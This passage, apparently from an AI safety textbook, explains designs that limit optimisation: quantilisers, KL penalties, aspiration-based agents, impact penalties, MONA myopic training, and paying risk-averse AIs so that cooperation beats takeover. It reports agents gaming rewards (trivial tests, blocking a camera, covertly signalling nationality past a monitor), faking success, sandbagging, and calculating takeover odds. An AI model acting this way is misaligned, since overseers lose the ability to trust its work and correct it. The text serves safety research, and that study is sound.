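If a customer can give a modest system an open-ended goal, developers may want a limit that holds for any goal. One option is to build the limit into how the system chooses actions. A maximiser takes the highest-scoring action it can find, however strange. Researchers have proposed alternatives that choose at random among good actions, aim for a set amount, are penalised for side effects, or learn from rewards for one step at a time. Each design makes the system somewhat less useful and relies on something outside the rule for choosing, such as a trusted source of actions or a competent overseer.

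### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with a system that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser needs a trusted source of actions, such as a record of what human traders do. It then chooses in four steps:

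1. List the actions the source might take, with the probability of each.
2. Rank them by expected utility.
3. Keep the best ones, down to the point where their probabilities add up to a fraction *q*.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to how often the source takes it.

With *q* = 1, the system copies the source. As *q* shrinks towards zero, the system gets closer to always picking the best action the source would ever take.

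The safety guarantee follows from the last two steps, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out. The actions that remain had a total probability of *q* and now share a total of 1. Each is therefore 1/*q* times as likely as before, apart from any action on the boundary, which gets a smaller increase. All other actions have become impossible. If the source takes action *a* with probability *D*(*a*) and the quantiliser takes it with probability *Q*(*a*), then for every action

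*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Let *h*(*a*) be the harm that the action does, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*)

The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the source's. So the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the source's. The utility function doesn't appear in this result, so the bound holds however badly the designers wrote that function and however well the system ranks actions by it.

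The table shows the highest risk that the bound allows if one in a million of the source's actions is catastrophic. It also gives a rough estimate of usefulness, assuming that the quality of the source's actions follows a normal curve and that the system ranks them correctly.

| *q* | Highest risk per decision | Highest risk over 1,000 independent decisions | Average quality, in standard deviations above the source's average |
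| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | About 10% | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3.4 |
| 0.000001 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 4.9 |

Each tenfold cut in *q* multiplies the permitted risk by ten and improves quality less than the previous cut. A system that makes thousands of decisions a day would need a fairly large *q*, or a source with a catastrophe rate much lower than one in a million.

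The actual risk may be well below the bound, which is reached only when the harmful actions all rank near the top. This can happen with ordinary harms. If surgeons skip washing their hands before 1% of operations, and those operations are always the fastest, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 that ranks operations by speed would skip handwashing every time and do 100 times as much harm of this kind as the surgeons.

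A chain of decisions can be riskier than the table suggests, and MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that ordinary quantilisers handle badly. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten harmful steps in a row, and the source takes the harmful option at each step one time in ten. The source completes all ten once in ten billion attempts. A system that quantilises each step separately, with *q* = 0.1, might take the harmful option every time. Quantilising whole ten-step plans instead keeps the risk to at most one in a billion, but makes the system less useful because it can be selective only once per plan.

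### When the useful plan is rare too

The bound is reassuring when people already do the task reasonably well and we want a system to do it as they do on a good day. It helps much less with tasks that people can't do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a source that behaves like a good human is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

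If only one in a million of the source's actions is a useful plan, *q* has to be about one in a million for the system to choose such a plan reliably. If catastrophic plans are just as rare, the bound on the risk is 1, which guarantees nothing. In general, the bound is roughly the frequency of catastrophic plans divided by the frequency of useful ones. If catastrophic plans are 1,000 times rarer than useful ones, the risk is at most about one in 1,000 per decision.

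A better source would improve that ratio. The post suggests using a language model as the source and prompting it to describe what a good and extremely capable person would do. Suppose the prompt makes useful plans 1,000 times more common and leaves catastrophic ones at one in a million. A *q* of 0.001 is then enough, which limits the risk to one in 1,000. If the prompt makes both kinds of plan 1,000 times more common, the system is no safer than before. The choice of *q* doesn't affect which of these happens.

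The post also shows how to approximate a quantiliser by taking several samples from the model and returning the best. If the system draws *N* samples, no answer can be more than *N* times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so the same bound applies with *N* in place of 1/*q*. This makes the design easy to try when the model is used, but training a system to choose this way by itself is harder. One of the two people who wrote *Risk-Averse AIs* called it an open problem in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

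Carey tested quantilisers on three simple games in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but its score counted only how far to the right it was. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward, but its score counted how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which a player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The trusted source for each game was a set of recordings of people playing it, ranging from 380 games of pinball to 3,835 attempts with the robot.

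Systems trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, for example, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers did better than these systems by the designer's standard, but only the most selective one, with *q* = 0.01, clearly beat a system that imitated the players, and only with the hopping robot. In the other two games, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, perhaps because they had few examples to learn from and could only approximate the rule.

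Carey also proves that quantilisation gives the best guarantee only when there is a limit on how much the score can underrate an action. Without such a limit, an action that looks mediocre might be vital, and a quantiliser may never take it. In that case, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

A quantiliser has some protection against building a harmful successor. MIRI points out that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but needn't be a good way to quantilise. If handing work to a maximiser is very rare in the source distribution, the quantiliser seldom does it either, because the same bound applies as for any other action.

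### Staying close to a trusted model

The penalty that developers use to stop a language model drifting from its original behaviour is a looser version of this idea. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula:

adjusted reward = reward − (1/*β*) × KL(new model, original model)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of drift that Kwa and colleagues examined in their work on heavy-tailed errors. A larger *β* means a weaker penalty. Without the penalty, training can make the model's answers repetitive or nonsensical while the reward keeps rising.

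A quantiliser limits how much more likely any single action can become, whereas the penalty limits the KL divergence, which averages the logarithms of those increases. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or about 4.6. A model allowed the same divergence, but with no limit on individual actions, could take a one-in-a-million action about 38% of the time and otherwise behave exactly as before. The quantiliser could take that action at most 0.01% of the time.

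A penalty, unlike a fixed allowance, discourages the action without limiting how often the model can take it. If the action brings more than 13.8/*β* in extra reward, the trained model does best by taking it more often than not. A more capable system may find actions with larger rewards, so a penalty strong enough for a weak system may not be enough for a strong one.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the penalty for departing from a trusted model stops being reliable for advanced agents when that model is a prediction of what a trusted person would do. If the person would never empty a client's bank account, that action has a probability of zero and the penalty for it would be infinite. But examples of the person's behaviour can't completely rule out the theft, so a model that has seen only those examples gives it some tiny probability.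 The penalty is then finite, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

Cohen and colleagues prove their result mathematically and say that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes. They also fine-tuned a language model with rewards and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice. They propose replacing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Under the new rule, doubt about whether the trusted person would take an action counts against taking it.

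*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar caution to the scores used by systems that generate many answers and return the one a reward model rates highest. Earlier work tried to stop such systems from exploiting the reward model by keeping their answers close to the original model's. This proposal instead lowers the score of any answer whose quality is uncertain. That could allow an unusual answer through if there is good evidence for it, but it depends on the system detecting when its score is unreliable.

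### Aiming for an amount instead of a maximum

Keeping a system close to a trusted source doesn't set how much of anything it should produce. A group that includes Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has designed agents whose goals specify amounts. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call the acceptable range of results an "aspiration". One example is to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most €1 each. An agent with this goal gains nothing by buying more than ten.

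An agent with a single number to hit is the easiest to follow. Suppose it should make ten paperclips on average and has three ways to begin:

| Way to begin | Lowest average total it can lead to | Highest average total it can lead to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bend wire by hand | 0 | 8 |
| Borrow a small press | 6 | 14 |
| Build a factory | 50 | 1,000 |

1. The agent works out these ranges in advance, by reasoning backwards from the end of the task.
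2. It picks a candidate freely, either at random or with the help of a safety rule.
3. If the target lies within the candidate's range, the agent goes ahead. The press passes this test, since 10 is between 6 and 14.
4. If the target lies outside the range, the agent aims for the nearest total that the candidate allows and balances it with some chance of an option on the other side of the target.
5. After each action, the agent looks at what happened and moves its target to the same relative position in the new range.

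Suppose the agent borrows the press. Its target of 10 is halfway between 6 and 14. If the press works well, the agent can expect to make between 8 and 20, so it aims for the midpoint, 14. If the press jams, the range is 4 to 8, so it aims for 6. When both outcomes are equally likely, the average is still 10. If the agent's model of the world is correct, repeating the last four steps guarantees that it hits its target on average, without ever having to look for the best action.

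However, the guarantee covers only the average, so it still allows some chance of a much larger result, as step 4 shows. If the agent's candidate is to bend wire by hand, it can aim for at most 8 paperclips. It could then choose a factory that makes at least 50 one time in 21, and the wire the rest of the time. The average would be exactly 10, but nobody who wanted ten paperclips would accept a one in 21 chance of a factory. The doubly bounded satisficer's coin toss has the same flaw.

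Safety therefore depends on how the agent chooses among the many policies that hit the target. Dima and colleagues discuss several criteria. The agent could prefer actions that keep the variance of its total low, which would rule out the gamble on the factory. If it has a record of how people do the task, it could stay close to their behaviour, as measured by KL divergence.

Their most original criterion is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos. In the simplest case, this is the logarithm of the number of different histories the agent could bring about. An agent with two possible moves at each of ten steps could produce 1,024 histories. One with four possible moves at each step could produce about a million, which gives it twice the disordering potential. An agent that avoids situations with high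 disordering potential has a reason not to acquire power that its task doesn't need.

The group advises against minimising any of these criteria outright, because that would bring back the extreme behaviour the design is meant to avoid. Instead, the agent would combine them into one score and pick an action at random, with safer actions more likely to be chosen. The reasoning is similar to that behind quantilisers, since an action chosen at random is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way.

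That argument may weaken as agents become more capable because, as with a satisficer that picks at random, they have a larger number of drastic plans to pick from, and those plans could become a larger share of the total. The ceiling on the target helps only with plans that overshoot it, so a harmful plan that produces exactly ten paperclips passes unless one of the safety criteria counts against it.

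An aspiration can include limits on specific harms. For example, the cauldron-filling broom could aim for at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron and at most a 0.1% chance of a flood. This target explicitly requires less than certainty. But the broom would be free to cause any harm its designers hadn't listed, as Mickey's broom was free to wet the floor.

The design need not make the agent much less useful, because the owner can set the target wherever it's needed. For a very hard task, though, the target may be close to the best achievable result, so few policies reach it and the agent has to behave almost like a maximiser. The design also assumes a finite world that never returns to an earlier state, with known probabilities for the outcomes of every action. The numerical experiments used small random environments and measured how many attempts the planner needed to prepare. They did not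 measure how safe its choices were.

### Penalties for changing what is possible

Few designers could list everything they care about, so an impact penalty tries to make a system avoid side effects without such a list. The best-known version is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alexander Turner and others introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). AUP gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be quite arbitrary, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them.

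Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a formula for it:

score(*a*) = *R*(*a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Qᵢ*(*a*) − *Qᵢ*(nothing)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(nothing)

*R*(*a*) is the reward for the main task. *Qᵢ*(*a*) is how well the agent could do at extra goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that goal. *Qᵢ*(nothing) is how well it could do at that goal if it did nothing now and then pursued only that goal, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

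In an invented example with the broom, there are three extra goals, and the broom could reach a value of 10 on each if it did nothing.

| Action | Chance that the cauldron is full | Values attainable on the extra goals | Penalty before multiplying by *λ* | Score with *λ* = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill the cauldron once, carefully | 0.999 | 10, 9.9, 10 | 0.003 | 0.9990 |
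| Keep pouring until the room floods | 0.9999 | 2, 5, 10 | 0.433 | 0.9956 |
| Seize the castle's water supply | 0.99999 | 30, 20, 10 | 1 | 0.9900 |

The penalty makes filling the cauldron once the broom's best option. Without it, the broom would seize the water supply for a tiny gain in certainty. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages the broom from acquiring power even when that would help with the extra goals. In this example, any *λ* between about 0.002 and 300 gives the right result. A weaker penalty permits the flood or worse, and a stronger one makes the broom do nothing.

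Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports tests of a penalty on actions that change how well an agent could achieve a set of extra goals. The tests used gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Agents with the penalty still earned their main reward, while changing little around them and keeping later options open. They also avoided side effects that nobody had told them to avoid, even when the extra goals were generated at random. This suggests that designers may not need to guess what people value. However, an agent in a gridworld has very few ways to do harm.

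The hardest choice is what to compare each action with. For a broom, doing nothing is safe. But if a car's computer does nothing on a motorway, the car crashes, and an agent that takes this as its standard pays a penalty for steering. Nor do the obvious alternatives work well. Suppose a machine's task is to stop a leak before it floods a cellar:

- If the comparison is with how things were at the start, the machine pays a penalty when other people change anything, so it has a reason to stop them.
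- If the comparison is with what would have happened had the machine never acted, then the cellar should be under water. Once the machine has its reward for stopping the leak, it can reduce its penalty by flooding the cellar.
- If the comparison is with doing nothing at this moment, as in AUP, the machine has no such reasons. But it could start something slow that it still has time to stop, which barely changes what it could achieve. If it then does nothing while the damage unfolds, it pays no further penalty.

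An agent could also get around the penalty by creating a successor. The penalty measures the agent's own ability to pursue the extra goals, so a successor that gathers power for itself might hardly affect it.

### An impact penalty on a language model

Overman and Bayati adapted AUP to language models, for which nobody can calculate the *Q* values exactly. They replaced the extra goals with a panel of weaker models, each of which scores every available action. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a safe default action. The system also adjusts *λ* as it goes, according to the rule

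new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (harm − *α*)

where *α* is the rate of harm that the operator will tolerate and *η* is the size of the adjustment. If *η* is 0.1 and *α* is 5%, a full violation raises *λ* by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one violation.

They tested this on text adventure games from a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the actions for things such as harm and dishonesty. The games have no option to do nothing, so the default was whichever action involved the fewest violations. In one game, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting, the results were:

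| Setting | Rate of avoidable violations | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the loosest target, the player committed far fewer violations than without the penalty and lost no reward. Reward fell mainly when the operator asked for very low rates of harm, and at the tightest target the player lost about a quarter of it. Another copy of Sonnet identified the violations, so the table omits any harms it missed.

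The method suits harms that an operator can tolerate occasionally and learn from. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. This is because the update rule raises *λ* only after something has gone wrong. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the default action is harmless and that the system learns promptly how much harm it has done.

Their analysis of the panel's quality also applies to rising capability. Let *B* be the most that any action can gain over the default, as scored by the main model, and let *κ* be the smallest penalty that any harmful action receives before multiplying by *λ*. The system is then safe whenever *λ* is at least *B*/*κ*. A more capable system may find plans with larger gains, which raises *B*. It may also find harmful plans that the panel barely penalises, which lowers *κ*. If *B* doubles and *κ* falls to a tenth, *λ* has to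 be 20 times as high to guarantee safety, and the penalty may then also rule out most of the useful actions.

An impact penalty can also block large changes that the system's owner wants. Curing a disease would change what nearly everyone could achieve, so a strong enough penalty would prevent it. The design therefore suits a household robot much better than a system meant to change the world substantially.

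### Rewarding one step at a time

The remaining design limits how far ahead training encourages an agent to plan. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action is credited with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to do something pointless or harmful now because it leads to reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this "multi-step reward hacking" when the agent needs at least two steps to get the undeserved reward. The agents that spent days investigating a scorer at Hugging Face were attempting something of this kind.

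MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected future rewards

A MONA agent learns to maximise

reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer bases approval of an action on how useful they expect it to be later. The agent can still learn to follow long plans, but only because each step looks sensible to the overseer, who must judge it without waiting to see how the plan turns out.

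Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on a programming task. The model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, and then for code that passed them. The reward did not depend on how thorough the tests were.

Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the model's code then passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Adding the pass rate to the correctness score gives 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so ordinary training should push the model towards trivial tests. With MONA, the choice of tests earns 0.9 either way, so training should not push the model towards either kind.

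The results matched this prediction. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents learned to write trivial tests. They earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agents earned less reward but wrote better programs, although both methods used the same reward scores.

In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but ordinary agents learned to signal it secretly through their tone. For example, one agent described the same finances as a strength when the applicant was Welsh and a worry when the applicant was English. The MONA agents didn't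 do this, and they scored about as well as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

The third experiment was a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent trained to plan far ahead learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, while an agent trained one step at a time did the task as intended. At intermediate planning horizons, this hacking became more likely as the horizon grew. When the overseer's judgement was poor, however, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

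The protection depends on approving actions without using their real outcomes. When the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the agent soon learned to signal nationality to that copy, and the hacking returned. The restriction is awkward because real outcomes are often the best evidence of whether an action was useful.

Myopic training also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The training also rewards the model for making its current action look good to the overseer, whether or not the action is good. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that developers divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. But a more capable system can do more in one step and may be more persuasive,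 so the steps may have to become smaller as systems improve.

MONA removes a reward for scheming across several steps, but it doesn't ensure that the system has no long-term goals. A system might bring such goals from earlier training or develop them for some reason that the reward doesn't control. For these agents, "modest" describes what training reinforces, and Carlsmith's doubts about inferring a system's goals from the length of its tasks still apply.

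These designs are less useful when a plan is good for reasons the overseer can't see. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would have had trouble learning it. Quantilisers are similarly unlikely to choose good plans that people hardly ever think of. Neither design provides a way to distinguish good unusual plans from bad ones without help from someone who can already tell them apart.

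Partly for this reason, the researchers recommend better monitoring rather than MONA for current systems. They see MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate. A company that followed this advice would have to decide when to switch to MONA, and then accept a less capable product than its rivals could offer.

The experiments also used overseers whose judgement was easy to supply. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing the perfect overseer in the gridworld with one that had learned from examples. The original team's published data provide the comparison:

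| Training | Hacked the reward | Did the task as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer never hacked the reward, but it seldom did anything useful. Heath warns that the overseer's signal may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack the reward. The trials were small, mostly with one run per setting and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Longer training might make the agent competent or lead it to hack the reward.

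## Whether limited wants make cooperation cheap

Developers would use MONA or a quantiliser to stop a system from pursuing a bad goal too effectively. Another approach accepts that a system may turn out misaligned, with goals its developers didn't intend, and tries to make cooperation its better option. The agent that needed 100 units cooperated because people would probably give it all it wanted. An AI with similarly limited wants might cooperate for a small payment, whatever it planned to spend the money on.

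### What a risk-neutral AI would charge

Suppose a misaligned AI wants as many paperclips as possible and can turn each unit of resources into one more paperclip. If it openly started making them, its developers would modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes paying the AI for its work and, subject to some vetting, letting it spend the money as it likes, so that it would lose its future pay if it rebelled and failed.

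This AI is risk-neutral, though, so it values a 50% chance of taking over the universe as much as getting half of it. To secure its cooperation, developers would have to offer more than half. If it thought there was only a 51% chance that they would keep their word, they would have to promise about 98%. It would have little reason to believe such an offer, and an AI that received so much might soon be able to seize the rest.

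### How caution lowers the price

Thornley and MacAskill therefore want developers to train AIs to approximate a particular utility function:

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

Here *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and *α* sets how risk-averse it is. This is constant absolute risk aversion, which doesn't decrease as the AI gets richer. The AI's utility can't exceed 1. With *α* = 0.01, $100 gives it a utility of 0.63 and $500 gives it 0.993, so any further wealth could add at most 0.007.

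Suppose an attempted takeover would succeed with probability *p*, and people would pay the promised sum *x* with probability *r*. If the attempt fails, or people break their word, the AI ends up with nothing and a utility of 0. If the attempt succeeds, its utility is practically 1. Rebelling is therefore worth *p* to the AI, and it prefers to cooperate if

*r*(1 − e^(−*αx*)) > *p*

which rearranges to

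*x* > (1/*α*) × ln(*r*/(*r* − *p*))

In Thornley and MacAskill's example, *α* is 0.01, the takeover has a 50% chance of success, and there is a 51% chance that people will pay. The fraction is 0.51/0.01, or 51. Since 100 × ln 51 is just over 393, an offer of $394 is enough.

Instead of that lump sum, an AI that discounts the future at 10% a year would accept about 10 cents a day. If it produces 100 tokens (fragments of text) a second, this is about 1.2 cents per million tokens, or roughly 0.1% of what leading companies charge for their best models.

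The total cost depends on whether copies of the AI care about one another's pay. If each copy cares about the others' pay as much as its own, paying one copy is enough. If each cares only about its own, a company running a million copies would pay about $100,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every copy many times the minimum, in case the AI is less cautious or less trusting than its developers think.

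The formula has no solution once *p* reaches *r*. No sum is worth more than 1 to the AI, so a promise that it believes with probability *r* can't be worth more than *r*. The table shows what happens as an AI gets better at taking over, if it is always 95% confident that people will pay:

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Price for a risk-neutral AI | Price with *α* = 0.01 | Price with *α* = 0.000001 |
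| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 53% of the universe | $75 | $747,000 |
| 90% | 95% of the universe | $294 | $2.9 million |
| 94% | 99% of the universe | $455 | $4.6 million |
| 94.9% | 99.9% of the universe | $686 | $6.9 million |
| 95% or more | No offer is enough | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

A more cautious AI cooperates for much less money, but caution doesn't change the chance of success at which no payment is enough. The price therefore gives little warning that the AI is close to that point. The AI with *α* = 0.01 still cooperates for $686 when its chance of success is 94.9%, but at 95% it won't cooperate for any sum.

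### Too much caution and too little

Caution is useful, but too much of it may lead an AI to petty theft, because a very cautious AI prefers small, nearly certain gains. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of an AI that can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With *α* = 0.01, cooperating is worth 0.50 to the AI and stealing only 0.09. With *α* = 0.1, which makes the AI more cautious, cooperating is worth 0.51 and stealing 0.63, so it steals.

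The switch comes at an *α* of about 0.07. Past that point, a larger payment doesn't help, because the AI already values $394 at almost 1. Developers would have to make the AI more confident that they will pay, or make the theft riskier.

The other direction leaves much more room for error. An AI with *α* = 0.000001 looks almost risk-neutral in everyday choices, seeing little difference between $1,000 for certain and a coin toss for $2,001. But in the original example it would cooperate for about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day, which a company could afford if the AI did the work of a brilliant research team.

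The utility function also has to apply to real resources. Developers could probably train an AI to want points on a screen, which would cost less to provide, but the AI might also want unlimited paperclips, and having plenty of points would not weaken that desire. Money, by contrast, can buy almost anything an AI might want. An AI that knows this and is cautious about money should also be cautious about whatever it would buy, so Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training on real resources would shape those deeper wants too.

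### Getting work from a cautious AI

An AI that is cautious with its own money may still take risks with other people's. Hedge-fund traders mostly dislike risking their own wealth, so their employers design bonuses that give them a reason to take risks with the fund's money.

*Risk-Averse AIs* applies the same idea to training. Developers would pay an AI according to its score on each task, using a formula under which a higher average score always means higher expected utility. If scores run from 0 to just under 1, the simplest such formula for an AI with *α* = 0.01 is

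payment = −100 × ln(1 − score)

A score of 0.5 earns $69, a score of 0.9 earns $230, and a score of 0.99 earns $461. Each additional point of score earns more than the last, which exactly offsets the decreasing value of each dollar, so the AI's utility equals its score. It should therefore be willing to gamble with its score but not with its money.

Payment might also discourage sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A misaligned AI has a reason to sandbag on work that would make its takeover harder. Suppose that resolving a safety-related conjecture would cut its chance of taking over from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI that was 51% confident of payment would require almost 2% of the universe in return, while the AI with *α* = 0.01 would require about $2.

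### Wants that are already cheap

A separate proposal, from March 2026, starts from the observation that some unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy, and it doesn't require training an AI to want less. An AI with the fitness-seeking motives seen in some current systems might just want a grader to give it a high score. Developers could give it one with almost no effort. They wouldn't have to let the score affect the version of the model they deploy, as long as the AI doesn't care about that.

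The proposal compares such preferences to hunger. Evolution gave people a strong desire for food, and a hungry enough person will lie or steal to get it, but someone with enough to eat can be decent. Societies mostly deal with this by making sure people can eat without stealing.

If an AI badly wants a high score and is doing safety research that nobody can fully check, it may produce work that only looks good. Hunger can cause a similar problem in dog training. Food works well as a reward while the trainer can see the dog, but hunger makes the dog less obedient when it is out of sight or somebody has spilled biscuits nearby.

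At present, developers often respond to misbehaviour by training against it. This can teach an AI to avoid only the misbehaviour that they are likely to catch, and each further round may make the rest harder to detect. Satisfying the preference would instead remove the AI's reason to misbehave. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers ask the AI what it wants, and offer it choices on real tasks between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble on something better.
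2. They look for a guaranteed outcome good enough that the AI would hardly risk it for anything else. For one AI this might be a score of 1, which it wouldn't give up for any gamble with more than a 1% chance of a score of 0.
3. They repeat this across many kinds of task, since the right outcome may vary.
4. After deployment, they give the AI that outcome on every task unless they catch it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work.

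A simple calculation shows why this might help. Suppose an AI has an impossible task, and scores run from 0 to 1. If it admits failure, it scores 0. If it fakes a success, it scores 1 if undetected and 0 if caught, so any chance of escaping detection makes faking worthwhile. If honest failure earned 0.9, the AI would fake success only if the chance of detection were below 10%. Many agents in the Hugging Face incident had impossible tasks and thought their scores were already ruined. A guaranteed score for honest failure might have given them a score to lose by faking success.

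### When a satisfied AI stops trying

By the same calculation, the model has less incentive to succeed, because if honest failure earns 0.9, real success adds only 0.1. A coding model that would have kept trying after its tenth failed test might now give up, especially if it also has some inclination to save effort. Training may have tuned several motives to work together, so that removing one unbalances the rest.

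The proposal's author thinks developers could measure this loss of usefulness and perhaps repair it with a little more training. Some people who commented on drafts expected almost no loss, while others expected enough to ruin the idea.

A more worrying possibility is that the easily satisfied preference was keeping a worse one in check. Suppose an AI's unintended motives are nine parts a desire for high scores and one part a desire for lasting power. Once it has all the score it wants, almost everything it still has to gain comes from power. Similarly, well-fed citizens who hate their government can spend less time looking for food and more time organising against it. The guaranteed score would still give the AI a strong reason not to get caught, which an AI that wanted only power wouldn't have. Even so, developers should be fairly sure that almost all of the AI's unintended preferences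 are easy to satisfy, and establishing that is harder than finding a few that are.

The AI may not want to help them find out. It might doubt that they will keep their promise, or think they would stop trusting it if it admitted to wanting high scores. When the author tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6 and explained why, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 more if it succeeded at the task, and the author paid. That answer may have been honest or may have been what training had taught the model to write about itself.

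Some preferences don't suit this kind of experiment. If an AI wants its developers to store its weights permanently, they can't honestly offer that on one task and withhold it on the next.

The method is mainly for an AI that mostly wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers, but does sloppy or dishonest safety work because it is chasing scores. An AI whose unintended preferences were all easy to satisfy would still attempt a takeover if it thought the takeover was more likely to succeed than its developers were to keep satisfying those preferences. The author expects systems vastly more powerful than humanity to remain at high risk of taking control even if developers satisfy every such preference.

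### Whether caution learned on small bets carries over

Developers can't safely teach an AI risk aversion by giving it real chances to take over the world, but they can train it on small gambles and hope that its caution extends to enormous ones.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested this on the small language model Qwen3-8B in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained the model on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In the test, it had to choose between a likelier modest gain, labelled "Cooperate", and a less likely but astronomical one, which stood for rebellion.

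Before training, the model cooperated about 2% of the time. The researchers tried several methods:

- Training on 1,000 worked answers that applied the formula with *α* = 0.01 raised the rate to about 70%.
- Replacing 300 of those with questions whose best options were exactly tied also gave about 70%.
- Training on 600 pairs of answers, with the cautious answer marked as better than the risk-neutral one, gave 52%.
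- Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals while it runs, gave 39%.

Similar effects appeared in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in Gemma and Llama models. The team also trained a reward model to score reasoning about gambles. It scored properly cautious reasoning above risk-neutral or overly cautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons, which suggests that judging the right degree of caution is easier than acting on it.

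Going from 2% to 70% over such a distance is impressive, but it isn't close to what safety requires. At a 70% rate, an AI facing ten independent choices of this kind would have only about a 3% chance of cooperating every time. Zhang and colleagues themselves say the result is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

Dhoot and colleagues, who trained models on first-person descriptions of a cautious AI, used the same benchmark. They wrote twelve such descriptions and compared the results with direct training on the benchmark's small gambles. The table gives the rate of cautious choices, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes:

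| Model | Before training | Average over the 12 descriptions | Best description | Best of three direct methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 49% | 54% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 77% | 86% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 32% | 39% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 69% | 91% | 89% |

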